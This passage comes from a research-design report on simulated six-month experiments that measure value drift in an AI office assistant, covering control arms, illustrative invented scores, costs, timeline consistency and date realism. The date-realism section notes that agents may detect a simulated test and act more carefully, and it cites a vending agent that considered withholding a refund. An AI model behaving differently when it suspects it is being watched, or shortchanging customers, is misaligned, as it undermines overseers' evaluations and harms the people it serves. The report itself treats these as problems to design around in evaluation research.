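Testing one change at a time would take 520,000 interactions to match the half-fraction's precision, so the half-fraction is the best starting point. If it shows a large combined effect, the researchers can run the other eight offices to find out which pair of changes is responsible.

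The half-fraction already contains the frozen and real-rate arms. Adding 10 runs each of the one-jump and sham arms brings the total to 260,000 interactions, and the tests add 50,000 requests. Using invented figures of 20,000 tokens per interaction or request and $2 per million tokens, the experiment would cost about $12,400. At two days per run, the 100 runs would take 200 days one after another, or two days if all ran in parallel.

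### How much drift would have happened anyway?

Suppose the researchers test how often the assistant checks a new supplier against the approved list when a colleague is in a hurry. The scores below are invented averages for 10 runs in each arm.

| Arm | Start | Week 26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| Sham | 90 | 83 | −7 |
| Real-rate | 90 | 75 | −15 |
| One-jump | 90 | 80 | −10 |

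The frozen arm lost 6 points without any outside change. The real-rate arm lost 15, so the changing world added 15 − 6 = 9 points of drift. Researchers who ran only the real-rate arm would attribute all 15 points to outside change, and those who ran only the frozen arm would miss the other 9. If the frozen arm had lost 15 points and the real-rate arm 6, outside change would have reduced the drift in the assistant's values by 9 points.

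The sham arm suggests that interruptions account for 1 of the 9 points, and the one-jump arm suggests that slow change did 5 points more damage than sudden change. But with a standard deviation of 6 and 10 runs per arm, the margin of error on the difference between any two arms is about 5.6 points. So the 9-point effect is fairly secure, but the 1-point and 5-point differences could easily be due to chance.

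Some of the 9 points may also come from outdated knowledge rather than value drift. To check, the researchers can repeat the final test with the relevant facts stated in each request, as in the privacy example. If the real-rate score rises from 75 to 80 and the frozen score stays at 84, outdated knowledge explains 5 of the 9 points, and the other 4 are better evidence of value drift.

They could still come from the new base model's own values. The half-fraction estimates the swap's average effect, but it can't separate the effect of the new model's values from the effect of its use of inherited notes. To separate the two, the researchers would need another arm in which the new model works in the changing office from week 1 and writes all its own notes. Ten such runs would add 26,000 interactions.

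The finished runs also provide what Qian and colleagues asked for, because each arm produces a different memory. In week 27, the researchers could give the same new tool update to copies of the agents from the frozen and real-rate arms. If the frozen arm's copies cope much worse, they probably learned to rely too much on their notes during half a year without change. For a fair comparison, both groups should use the same base model and start with tools they know equally well.

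### Keeping the story consistent

The details of a scripted office can easily contradict each other. The newspaper might praise a supplier's new ordering system in a run where the supplier still uses the old one, or a new manager might cite a policy that the office hasn't adopted. An agent that notices may start to distrust its sources, and the researchers would then be measuring its reaction to mistakes in the script.

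Designers can avoid many of these errors by generating everything from one list of events. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) formalize this idea in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, where a single hidden variable determines both the inputs and the right answers at any moment. For the forced-labour report, one entry in the list would produce the newspaper article, the dates when colleagues change their minds and any later emails that mention the scandal.

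Software for this already exists. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,120 test scenarios in simulated smartphones, where a person's contacts match their messages and calendar. Events in each scenario can depend on one another or happen at set times. But these scenarios test short tasks such as arranging a party, and keeping 26 weeks consistent is much more work.

Switching changes on and off makes it even harder. If the tools stay fixed, the designers also have to remove any news about the supplier's new system. Some consequences belong to two kinds of change at once, such as when a newcomer arrives already opposed to the chair factory. The designers have to decide which switch controls each consequence before they see any results.

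### Would the agent notice that the dates are false?

The assistant might notice that the passage of time is simulated, since the two-day run contains plenty of clues. Its files could all carry timestamps from the same two days, and a live web page could show the real date. The base model may also remember events from after the simulated date. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often agents notice these clues during long runs, but it could matter if they do, as with the vending model that considered withholding a refund.

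Several precautions would help:

- Every clock the agent can read, including file timestamps and email headers, should show the simulated date.
- The simulated half-year should begin after the training data of both base models ends. Otherwise, the model swap could bring in knowledge of the future.
- The simulated clock should stop while the model is thinking. Froger and colleagues found that models which reasoned at length often missed deadlines, although they could do the same tasks when the clock stopped. In the two-day run, a clock that never stopped would advance 91 minutes for every minute of thought.

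At the end of each run, the researchers should also ask copies of the agent what the date is and whether anything seemed artificial. An office where nothing changes for 26 weeks may look more suspicious than one where people leave and tools break. If agents in the frozen arm suspect a test more often and behave more carefully as a result, the comparison would overstate the harm from outside change.

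### Can anyone script a realistic future?

A language model could write the whole timeline cheaply, as GPT-4o did for the dialogues in PreCoMem. But it learned about offices from text written before its training ended, so the futures it writes will probably resemble the past. Human designers can bias a timeline too. Souza and colleagues warn that researchers who create their own drift may, even unconsciously, choose data that confirm what they hoped to find.

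The best reply is to leave as little as possible to the writer's imagination. The designers can take the rates from field data, the tool changes from real software updates and the news from dated articles, so that the model fills in only the wording of emails and conversations. They can also move the dates of events at random in each of the 10 repeats so that the result doesn't depend on one storyline, and use the same 10 schedules in every arm that follows the timeline. Qian and colleagues recommend eventually checking simulated users against real records from people who have agreed to share them. None of these steps would produce a new kind of event, so the results would apply only to familiar kinds of change.

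A more realistic experiment is also harder to control. Live news and real colleagues would make the office more convincing, but two runs would never face the same events, so the researchers couldn't subtract one run's results from the other's. Scripted colleagues can act the same way in every run, but they may forgive mistakes that real ones wouldn't.

Souza and colleagues recorded real insects with an optical sensor while controlling the changes, so they had real data and knew what had changed and when. A company could do something similar with a real assistant by choosing the dates of its policy changes and tool updates in advance and testing copies of the assistant before and after each one. This would take the full six months and couldn't include a frozen arm. But if the real assistant's scores changed in roughly the same way as those in the real-rate arm, there would be much more reason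 to trust the simulation's results for the frozen arm.
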